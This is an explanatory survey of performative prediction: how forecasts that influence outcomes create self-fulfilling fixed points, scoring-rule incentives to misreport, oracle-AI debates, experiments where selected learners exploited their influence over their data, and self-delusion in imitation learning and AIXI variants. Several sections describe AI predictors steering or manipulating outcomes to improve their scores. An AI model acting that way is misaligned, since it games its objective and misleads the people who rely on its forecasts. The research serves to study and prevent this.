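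Over n cases, such a rule produces n forecasting functions. Each function turns facts about a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, into a probability. Perdomo's final predictor picks one of these functions at random for every new case. It then passes a chosen set of tests that each compare average forecasts with average outcomes for certain kinds of cases or certain ranges of forecasts. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The result applies when forecasts influence the outcome but not the facts about the case, and it assumes that the same forecast always has the same effect.

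In the example with the jump at one half, a suitable predictor announces 50 percent half of the time and 50.1 percent otherwise. The event occurs 51 percent of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1 percent of the time after the higher one. The average forecast and the overall frequency are therefore both 50.05 percent, although the lower forecast is one percentage point too low and the higher one is one point too high. A test that separated forecasts above 50 percent from the rest would detect these errors, but continuous tests would not.

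Perdomo uses the same example to show that calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. Forecasts near 50 percent have an average squared error of about 0.25 and explain none of the variation in the outcomes. If the predictor always announced 0 percent instead, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01. The record of the 50 percent forecasts does not show that a different forecast would make the outcomes so much more predictable.

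Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, prove a related result about games. Suppose all players hear a public forecast of how everyone will play and choose their best responses to it. If the forecasts pass the continuous calibration test, the long-run frequencies of play approach mixtures of Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A bank run can be modeled as a game with two such equilibria, one where all depositors withdraw and one where all of them stay, and calibration is compatible with either.

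### How a small advantage accumulates

Some predictors announce a specific outcome instead of a probability. When predicting the text of a future speech, for example, no one can list the probabilities of all possible texts, and the most probable text may be atypical. A natural solution is to sample one text from the predictor's probability distribution.

Feedback can make a predictor favor one outcome more and more. Suppose the possible outcomes are A and B. Whenever the predictor announces B, B happens. When it announces A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens otherwise. The predictor assumes that B has a fixed probability, unaffected by its announcements, and estimates it from past outcomes. If its estimate is q and it announces B with that frequency, then B happens with frequency q + 0.01(1 − q), which is higher than q unless q is already 1. Its estimate keeps rising, and in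 the limit it always announces B. This happens from any starting estimate, as long as the predictor has not ruled out any range of probabilities in advance.

How fast the predictor moves toward announcing only B depends on how it weights old data. If it estimates q anew in each round from a large batch of recent outcomes, the share of A announcements halves about every 69 rounds. If it gives all past outcomes equal weight, each new outcome changes the estimate less than the one before. After n outcomes, the share of A is on average proportional to n^(−0.01), so halving it takes 2^100 times as much data, and in practice such a predictor would never get close to announcing only B.

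If announcements of A also came true every time, then every value of q would be a fixed point, and chance would determine which one the predictor approached. A predictor that announces B with the probability given by Laplace's rule would then be mathematically the same as Pólya's urn, which starts with one black and one white ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same color. The share of black balls always converges, and its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Similarly, the predictor's probability for B might settle at 23 percent or at 81 percent, depending mostly on its early announcements, and it would match the observed frequency in either case.

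### Why past accuracy doesn't reveal the alternatives

A newspaper that has settled at 10 percent and one that has settled at 90 percent are both perfectly calibrated. Bank runs are nine times as common in the second case, but both newspapers have the same expected squared error, which at a fixed point is p(1 − p), or 0.09 here. A scoring rule can distinguish between other fixed points, such as 10 and 60 percent, which matters if the predictor tries to maximize its score. But neither newspaper's record contains evidence of what would have happened after a very different forecast.

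This also limits what universal induction can learn from such a record. The outcomes at 90 percent look exactly like tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. A short program can describe this coin, so the coin is one of the Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor would learn it from the record. The predictor still has a grain of truth despite the feedback, because this hypothesis gives the right probabilities for all the data. The hypothesis is wrong only about what would happen if the newspaper announced 10 percent.

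Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that such a model produces are always consistent with it. Merton made the same point about prophets who cite the course of events as proof that they were right. In one of his examples, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few other ways to find a job, so some did break strikes, which the unionists took as confirmation of their belief. The evidence against it came from industries where unions had admitted Black workers, who had then almost entirely stopped breaking strikes. More observations from the unions that still excluded them would only have strengthened the belief.

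## Whether a predictor scored for accuracy will steer the outcome

A predictor can end up at one self-fulfilling forecast rather than another by accident, like the newspaper in the bank-run example. It steers the outcome only if the predictor, or the process that produced it, favors a forecast because of the forecast's effects. Bayesian updating does not favor forecasts for this reason, but some kinds of training do, and so does an expert who deliberately maximizes an accuracy score.

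### Updating, selecting and maximizing

Suppose a website announces the probability that each of many similar crowdfunding campaigns will reach its target. Backers prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast raises the probability of success:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6)

The only self-consistent forecast is 60 percent. The table shows what happens after four different announcements, with squared error as the penalty.

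| Announced probability | Campaigns that succeed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 0.264 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

A Bayesian predictor that follows Laplace's rule announces roughly the share of past campaigns that succeeded. When its forecast is above 60 percent, fewer campaigns succeed than predicted, and when it is below 60 percent, more do. The forecast therefore approaches 60 percent, even though the rule never compares the effects of different announcements.

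Suppose the website's developers build 101 predictors, each of which always announces the same whole percentage. They try each one on its own set of campaigns and keep the one with the lowest average error. With enough data, they will keep the one that announces 80 percent, although none of the 101 contains any information about backers. Its average error is only slightly lower than that of the predictor that announces 60 percent, so detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand campaigns per predictor. A commenter on *predictors as agents* noted more generally that choosing the best of many random parameter settings favors self-fulfilling predictions. Gradient-based training, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its error, need not have this effect.

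An expert who knows f and wants the best expected score will also announce 80 percent, but by calculation instead of trial and error.

### Why the best-scoring report is usually wrong

Raising the forecast from 60 to 80 percent adds 0.0144 to the cost of misreporting, (p − f(p))². It also moves the true probability from 60 to 68 percent, which makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the rest of the penalty, f(p)(1 − f(p)), by 0.0224. Calculus gives the general condition for a best report strictly between 0 and 1, where f′(p) is the slope of f:

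p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 1/2)

Such a report is honest only if the slope is zero there or the report is exactly one half. The traffic service with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p meets this condition because its fixed point is 50 percent. If drivers responded half as strongly, the fixed point would be about 61.5 percent, but the best-scoring announcement would be about 59.4 percent. Announcing the lower number would attract a few more drivers to the bridge and make jams slightly more predictable.

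Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest report earns the highest expected score when reports have no influence. For every such rule, there are reaction functions f with a single fixed point that is not the best report. This can happen even when the slope of f is below 1 everywhere. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

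They also limit how wrong the best report can be. The distance between the report and the true distribution is at most

L_f · L_G / γ

- L_f is the largest change in the outcome's distribution per unit of change in the forecast.
- L_G is the steepest slope of G, where G(p) is the expected score of an honest report when the true distribution is p.
- γ is a lower limit on how strongly G curves, and therefore on how quickly the cost of misreporting grows.

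For a single event and squared error, the error in the announced probability is at most half of L_f, so reports must be nearly honest if the expert has little influence. In the crowdfunding example, the bound is 20 percentage points and the actual error is 12.

With only two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. The error depends on the slope of G divided by its curvature, and if G is the exponential function e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 40, the best report in the crowdfunding example is off by 1 percentage point. However, the penalty for a small misreport is then almost 800 times as large at a true probability of two thirds as at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has penalties that vary this unevenly. They warn that a model trained with such a rule might predict probabilities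 near one half much less accurately.

A nearly honest expert may still prefer one fixed point to another. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. In the bank-run example, the forecast of 90 percent would be the best-scoring fixed point under the exponential rule.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L_f. For small L_f, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to L_f.

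In simulations with squared error, two outcomes and linear reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1, the worst error matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5, where it reached 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes, the best report is 0 or 100 percent, and the true probability follows it more closely, so the error falls. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for five outcomes and obtained results for 948 of them. The average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Half were below 0.076. These functions are simple and artificial, so the figures don't measure how much influence real forecasts have, but they show that sizable errors don't require specially chosen cases.

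### Whether universal induction tries to be accurate

These results all concern an expert who chooses reports to maximize a score. In 2011, users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, debated whether a Solomonoff predictor does anything similar. The debate began with a post by Karl, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Karl proposed starting with a program that predicts the outputs of other programs, using it to find a better program of the same kind, and repeating this until the result was a fast and close approximation of universal induction.

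One commenter thought pure prediction was harmless because a box that printed exact Solomonoff probabilities would not try to manipulate its operator, whereas AIXI, which acts for reward, would. The user roystgnr replied that this changes once the box receives data about the results of its own predictions. Approximations are usually more accurate when the world varies less, so the search for an accurate predictor becomes a kind of goal in the real world.

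The same user added an argument that would apply even with unlimited computing power. If a predictor forecasts the fifth number in a series from the first four, and people act on its forecast, the fifth number depends on the forecast too. A predictor that detected this would have to look for fixed points, or self-fulfilling prophecies.

One participant found this convincing. They had first thought that Solomonoff induction was immune because it is uncomputable and so cannot contain a model of itself, but now suspected that a computable approximation might not be immune. Another participant also thought Solomonoff induction was immune, but because it does not aim to minimize its error.

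The argument about error is stronger. M's forecast depends only on the past bits, and the calculation never uses future errors to choose between outputs. This doesn't depend on M being uncomputable, since Laplace's rule is computable and doesn't steer either. The example of the fifth number shows what a predictor would have to do to be accurate, but not that updating would make it do so.

Whether an approximation of universal induction will steer the outcome depends on how people build it. Karl's method selects programs by how accurately they predict the output of other programs. Those other programs have no side effects, and no announcement can change what they print. The method could favor steering if it scored candidates on real events that happened after people had read the forecasts. Karl did want to predict real events, such as a research institute's future publications.

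### The argument of the Predict-O-Matic story

In Abram Demski's 2019 story about Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns from its mistakes, the characters disagree about whether it will manipulate the world.

When several forecasts may each make themselves true, a learning process may reach one of them without ever comparing it with the others, as in the bank-run example, or it may never settle. So the machine may not have to choose among them, contrary to what an intern argues.

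An engineer replies that the machine does not distinguish its answer from the observation it expects. The probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, would then be the probability of an event given itself, which is always 1. This is true only while the machine does not represent its announcements separately. "The website announces 80 percent" and "the campaign succeeds" are different events, and the probability of success given the announcement is 68 percent. A machine with data on both could learn this.

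The machine adjusts its outputs toward what happened, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act for reward, favors whatever scored well. This difference explains why, in the crowdfunding example, adjusting toward observed outcomes leads to 60 percent and selecting by score leads to 80 percent.

An economist compares the predictor to a prediction market whose traders are parts of the predictor, each gaining influence by improving on the current forecast. A trader who can affect events profits most by causing an event that the market has given a low probability, so the predictor might make the world more surprising. However, the traders can affect the world only through the forecast they produce together. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market whose forecasts can affect events, and find that the forecasts are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.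 In that model, at least, a forecast far from a fixed point would require a trader with considerable influence over it.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a learning system would by default treat itself like any other object. Its model of the world might include a box that makes accurate forecasts, but would not represent that box as the system itself. The system also would not have access to a forecast before it finished computing it.

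Commenters objected that machine learning favors simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the box. The discussion then turned to the source of the training data. If developers train the system on a fixed set of past cases, its outputs cannot change the data, so a model that allows for its own influence has no advantage. If they instead score its forecasts of the future against what happens, such a model can do better than its rivals, so training may favor it.

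### Experiments with learners that can shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method while keeping the same performance measure can lead a learner to exploit its influence. They used small learners in two simple environments.

In one environment, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

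The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so they intended it to defect.

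With ordinary gradient-based training, the learners behaved as intended in both environments. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance to improve later rounds. Each learner's updates were still based only on the current round, but the selection step favored learners that had made their later rounds easier. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this sacrifice more common.

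It also happened when selection took place after every round, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picked up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, made a similar mistake without any population. A learner that usually repeats its last action tends to compare defecting after defection, which earns −1/2, with cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though defecting always earns more in the current round.

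As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every round, so that a different learner received the benefit of a sacrifice. In most cases, this "context swapping" made the learners behave much like learners trained in the ordinary way. With ten learners and selection after every round, however, up to 20 percent of choices were still cooperative.

They also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically all one type of user. Only learners with an accuracy above 60 percent caused this extra shift,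 and less accurate learners caused less shift than under ordinary training. Context swapping did not work well here.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, also trained models in a toy environment, and these models did learn to manipulate outcomes through their predictions. Removing the incentive afterwards reduced the manipulation more slowly and less completely than training the models in a zero-sum competition for accuracy, so manipulation can persist after the incentive for it is gone.

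Both studies built environments that reward influencing the data. They show that selection can produce steering without anyone intending it, but they do not estimate how often large AI models steer outcomes.

### When training leads to an honest forecast

One reply to these worries is that developers can train a predictor so that it never gains from its influence. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain how ordinary gradient-based training can do this. After each forecast p, the developers observe the outcome y (1 or 0) and adjust p to reduce (y − p)², treating y as given. The average gradient is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at a fixed point.

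The full slope of the expected error also includes the term f′(p)(1 − 2p), which accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the crowdfunding example, the two terms at 80 percent are 0.24 and −0.24. They cancel, so an expert who counts both has no reason to change the forecast. Training that omits the effect on the outcome uses only the first term and keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 60 percent.

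Small enough adjustments bring the prediction to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. This condition is weaker than the one for complete retraining. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, small adjustments lead to 50 percent, although full retraining may never reach it. If the slope is above 1, the adjustments lead away from the fixed point. When there are several stable fixed points, the starting point still affects which one the prediction reaches, but training does not favor a fixed point for having a better score.

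Treutlein and Hudson prove a similar result about regret, the difference between a forecaster's total score and the best expert's. If the experts are scored on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own announcements, average regret goes to zero exactly when the forecasts become accurate on average. Scoring each expert on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused rewards steering instead. M's guarantee on logarithmic loss is of the first kind, which rewards accuracy.

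The incentive to steer returns if any part of the training compares forecasts by the scores that followed them. Treutlein and Hudson give several examples:

- Policy-gradient methods estimate how the average score changes with the forecast, and so include the forecast's effect on the outcome.
- A Q-learner that tries random forecasts and records their scores would learn that 80 percent scores best.
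- A search over learning algorithms that uses total error as its criterion would prefer algorithms that steer.

Choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment has the same effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires *consequence-invariant training*, which would rule out this kind of selection. Some developers may want a model to exploit its influence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the aim of its field as finding algorithms whose models perform well on the data distributions they cause, and by that standard 80 percent is the better forecast.

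Another proposal is to make the predictor myopic, so that it considers only its score on the current question. A truly myopic learner would have no reason to make the sacrifices in Krueger and colleagues' tests, because the benefits come in later rounds. But the crowdfunding expert's gain from announcing 80 percent comes on the campaign being forecast, so myopia doesn't remove that incentive unless the predictor also treats the outcome of the current question as given. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein say that myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle, and that whether it is nearly sufficient depends on how dangerous it is for an oracle to choose among fixed points.

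Even if developers train a predictor only on historical data, they cannot be sure how it will behave once people read its forecasts. It might predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, predict what will happen given its forecast, or search for the forecast with the best expected score. All three rules would produce the same forecasts and the same training error on the historical data, because the predictor's forecasts never affected those outcomes.

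## When a predictor treats its own outputs as evidence

A predictor's own outputs can mislead it if they are included in its data, even if nobody reads them. Suppose a traffic service keeps a private log of forecasts and jams. A human forecaster used to write the forecasts after checking a calendar of roadworks that isn't in the log. A forecast of 90 percent usually came before a jam, and a predictor trained on the log learns this correctly. Then the forecaster retires, and the predictor writes the morning forecasts instead, by sampling from its own probabilities. One morning it happens to write "90 percent". When it predicts that evening's traffic, it treats this entry as a sign of roadworks, although it has never had access to the calendar.

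In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such errors self-delusions. They can occur when a predictor learns from someone who had information that isn't in the data, and then produces part of the data itself.

### Seeing a value and setting it

The error is to confuse two ways of learning a variable's value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain them with Judea Pearl's example, in which the season affects both how long a farm's sprinkler runs and how much it rains. A visitor who sees that the sprinkler has been running for hours can infer that the season is probably dry, but a farmer who decides to run it for hours learns nothing about the season from doing so.

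If the sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement slippery, the joint probability has one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

p(season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(rain | season) · p(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

Conditioning on the sprinkler's running time keeps all four factors, so the running time is evidence about the season. Intervening removes the factor p(sprinkler | season), because the season no longer determines the running time once the farmer sets it. The notation do(a) means that someone has set the value a from outside.

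### A prize in one of two boxes

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the box with the prize, let a be the box someone opens, and let o be what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows θ always opens θ. A predictor that sees only a and o correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

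Now the predictor takes the expert's place and samples a box from its own probabilities, which amounts to flipping a coin. Its beliefs about θ then depend on how it treats the choice:

conditioning: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | a, θ)

intervening: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | a, θ)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. The table shows the result if the coin picks box 1 and nobody has opened it yet.

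| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the expert opens box 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief after conditioning on the choice | 1 | 0 |
| Belief after intervening | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A predictor that conditions on its own output is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain if the coin had picked box 2. The true chance is one half either way. If the predictor then finds the frog, it has observed something it gave probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define how it should update.

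Intervening still lets the predictor learn from the results of its choices, though it ignores the choices themselves as evidence. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, it uses the factor p(o | a, θ) to infer that the prize is in box 2.

A neural network that predicts each entry from the previous ones will make this mistake even without an explicit variable for θ, because in its data the prize always followed the choice of a box.

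### How the error can survive contrary evidence

In the box example, one frog is enough to reveal the mistake, but it can last much longer if the expert and the results are less reliable. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

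Suppose the predictor takes over and picks machine 3. If it conditions on this choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one rival, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies the odds by 3 and a loss divides them by 3, so a pick followed by a loss still doubles them. After four picks of machine 3, with one win and three losses, the odds have risen by a factor of 144. If the predictor instead treats its picks as interventions, the same results reduce the odds by a factor of 9.

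In one of three simulated runs with conditioning, the predictor picked the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In another, it mostly picked a different inferior machine, and in the third it settled on the best one. In three runs with intervening, it tried more machines early on, and it picked the best one in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each run. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but the odds explain why the predictor can get stuck.

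When the predictor treats its own actions as interventions, sampling an action is equivalent to Thompson sampling. The predictor draws one hypothesis about the hidden facts according to its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

### When the two rules agree

Conditioning and intervening give the same predictions if the predictor observes everything that influenced the expert. In the box example, a predictor that knows θ learns nothing more from a. The difference between conditioning and intervening is small if other observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

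The right rule also depends on what causes what. Suppose the expert picked a box at random and an organizer then put the prize in that box. The records would look the same, with each box chosen half the time and a prize every time. But a predictor that took over would be right to expect the prize, because its choice would determine where the prize went. So records of a and o alone can't show which rule is right.

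Language models are a practical case, because they generate text one word at a time and use that text as input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model then treats its own guess as good evidence that Maxwell was the author. A larger model or more training text written by people would not solve this, because the model's predictions about such text were already correct.

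### Training with an expert who answers every time

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions. In each training episode:

1. The trainers draw the hidden fact θ at random and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take next, and samples its own action from these probabilities.
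3. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the model's penalty is the logarithmic loss of its prediction.
4. The trainers discard the expert's action. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model receives the same kind of penalty for its prediction of the response.

The histories that the model is trained on thus contain only actions that it sampled without access to θ, so an action carries information about θ only through its results. The predictions with the lowest expected penalty are therefore the ones that intervening gives, as Ortega and colleagues prove for models flexible enough to represent them. In the box example, the model would open the wrong box half of the time and learn to predict the prize with probability one half. Training blocks gradients through the sampled actions because it must not adjust them to reduce later penalties.

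This method needs an expert who is available throughout training, because recordings are not enough. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else that day. Adding more recordings doesn't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

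Later work has made progress under extra assumptions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) credits Ortega and Daniel Braun with first pointing out the problem in 2010. It presents a method for cases where the expert knows more than the imitator, which did better in several tests than simply copying the expert's actions. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), researchers have also studied which causal structures allow an imitator to match an expert exactly.

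### Retraining on the model's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues use a remedy that needs no expert after the initial training. They let the model act, record the actual outcomes, and train it further on them.

One test of this used a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It could learn the first ten digits from them but had to guess the rest. It also learned that the padlock opens once a player has finished setting the switches, which was true for the experts but not for its own guesses.

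Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the relative entropy between the model's probability that the padlock was open and the true probability. After further training on the model's own games, with the failures labeled as failures, this measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, but its predictions now reflected how often its guesses failed. A model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05 percent of cases, so learning from experts first was still useful.

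Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The two results are compatible because the padlock records included the environment's real response to each attempt. If a model's guess that Maxwell was the author is added to the training text uncorrected, that text contains one more statement that he was.

### Outputs as evidence about who is acting

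An action can also be evidence about the person who takes it. Douglas and colleagues give an example in which this misleads a model that observes the whole state of the game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. All other sequences lose.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they rarely choose two more, so two thirds of winning games start with a heart. When asked to continue a winning game from the beginning, the model therefore chooses a heart two thirds of the time. After a diamond, however, it would always choose two more, since no other continuation wins. The model usually avoids the best opening because it predicts as if a less capable player will make the remaining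 moves. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this. The model starts with a diamond a third of the time before retraining, half of the time after one round, two thirds after two, and four fifths after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on an optimal strategy if the game has finitely many states, actions and moves, with a win-or-lose reward at the end, and the starting model gives every action some probability. Two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as one half.

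Keeping only the winning games selects them by their results, so the same method would restore a forecaster's incentive to steer the outcome. The padlock remedy avoids this because it keeps the failures too.

These experiments used small models and simple games, but larger language models show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models performed a long series of simple steps and became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted more errors into the earlier steps, accuracy at step 100 fell further, and using larger models did not reduce the effect. This may be because models learn from the examples in their input, including their own mistakes. That explanation doesn't require a false belief about a hidden fact, so the effect is closer to the card game than to the boxes.

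### Whether a physical AIXI would decide that its actions do nothing

AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence, because its hypotheses take those actions as inputs. The hypotheses can still differ in what effects they assign to the actions. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to favor a hypothesis in which its actions have no effect.

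Suppose the agent runs on a computer in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire, and that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe have a short description that the agent can discover. Two models then predict its observations perfectly. The *control model* simulates the universe but sets the signals on the output wire to the agent's chosen actions. The *physics-only model* does not take these actions as input. It simulates everything, including the computer, and the simulated computer puts the same signals on the wire.

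The control model is longer because it has to specify where and when the actions replace the simulated signals. Christiano assumes this takes about 10,000 bits, which he considers optimistic. The control model then has 2^(−10,000) times the prior weight of the physics-only model. Both models predict every observation correctly, so no evidence changes this ratio.

In the physics-only model, every action leads to the same reward, so this model doesn't affect the agent's choice. The choice depends on the other models, many of which are much shorter than the control model. In one of them, actions do nothing unless the agent outputs a certain string of 19 digits, which earns a large reward. The agent might output this string, get no reward, and move on to a similar model with a different string. Christiano expects the agent to behave erratically.

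One commenter objected that AIXI's hypotheses need no bits to describe its actions, because they receive the actions as inputs and only have to explain the observations. This favors the control model if the agent's computer is hard to describe. The control model can leave out the computer and its program, while the physics-only model has to simulate both to get the right signals. In Christiano's scenario, however, the short description of the universe already produces the computer, so leaving it out doesn't make the control model shorter. The control model is shorter only if describing the computer takes more bits than connecting the actions to the wire. For an agent that models only its surroundings, the computer could well take more.

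Another commenter expected the strange models to cancel out, since for every model that rewards a certain string there is one that punishes it. They would cancel only if the two models in each pair had equal weight. If the rewarding model's program is one bit shorter, that model has twice the weight, and even a small difference in weight can decide what the agent does when the more probable models don't affect the choice.

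Exact AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can simulate it, and the argument applies only to approximations. Christiano suggests that an approximation might avoid the problem because it can't fully simulate itself. It can check the physics-only model's predictions for the output wire only occasionally, but it can check the control model's almost all the time, so it might continue to favor the control model. Christiano doubts this would last. People can't simulate their own brains either, yet many conclude that physics determines what they do. An agent that could observe its own hardware would also see what causes the signals on the wire.

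### Joint AIXI

AIXI's treatment of actions also has a drawback. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot would keep going back into these rooms. It plans its actions instead of predicting them, so each time it would expect to behave as planned.

An obvious alternative is to apply universal induction to actions and observations together. Wyeth and Hutter analyze an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It uses the universal distribution M for one long sequence in which actions alternate with percepts, meaning observations and rewards. It then chooses actions by their expected reward under M. If h is the history so far, M's probability for the percept e after action a is

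M(e | h, a) = the sum over all hypotheses ν of w_ν(h, a) · ν(e | h, a)

The weight w_ν(h, a) is proportional to ν's prior weight times the probability that ν assigns to the history and to action a. This is the conditioning formula from the box example, with ν in place of θ. Hypotheses gain weight if they predict the agent's actions well, including action a, which the agent is only considering.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent has a 90 percent chance of pulling the left lever, which pays out 20 percent of the time. Under the second, the agent has a 10 percent chance of pulling the left lever, which pays out 80 percent of the time. AIXI would assign a 50 percent probability to a payout if it pulled the left lever. Joint AIXI would assign 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.8, or 26 percent, because it would treat pulling the lever as evidence for the pessimistic hypothesis.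 Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

### An environment that echoes each action

Joint AIXI can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept repeats the last action. AIXI learns this environment because of dominance, which means that whatever actions it takes, its mixture gives the resulting sequence of percepts a probability that never falls below some positive constant. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives the percept sequence goes to zero. They take such an action sequence from the 2011 result on copied bits, where M repeatedly overestimates the probability that the sequence will end.

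Normalizing M helps here, as it does with copied bits. Joint AIXI then learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct next percept goes to 1 for any infinite sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

The failure without normalization requires a particular, uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because the agent's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. The class may therefore contain no hypothesis that gives the right probabilities for the whole history, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it may never choose a sequence that causes the failure. It is not known whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

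### Predicting actions without learning from them

Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe a mixture whose hypotheses assign probabilities to actions but whose weights change only in response to percepts. It dominates AIXI's mixture, so it learns the echo environment whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI therefore fails in that environment because it updates on actions, not because its hypotheses predict them.

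In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) develops a theory of agents from the same rule. Each hypothesis is a program that generates whole histories of actions and observations. Its weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probabilities it assigned to the observations. The agent samples its next action from the weighted mixture.

Ortega explains the rule with two programs that agree about how the world responds to every action but disagree about which actions to take, so the world's responses can never be evidence for one over the other. If the agent also updated on its actions, it would favor whichever program better predicted the actions it had happened to sample. As with Pólya's urn, early chance choices would make similar choices more likely, although the agent had learned nothing about the world.

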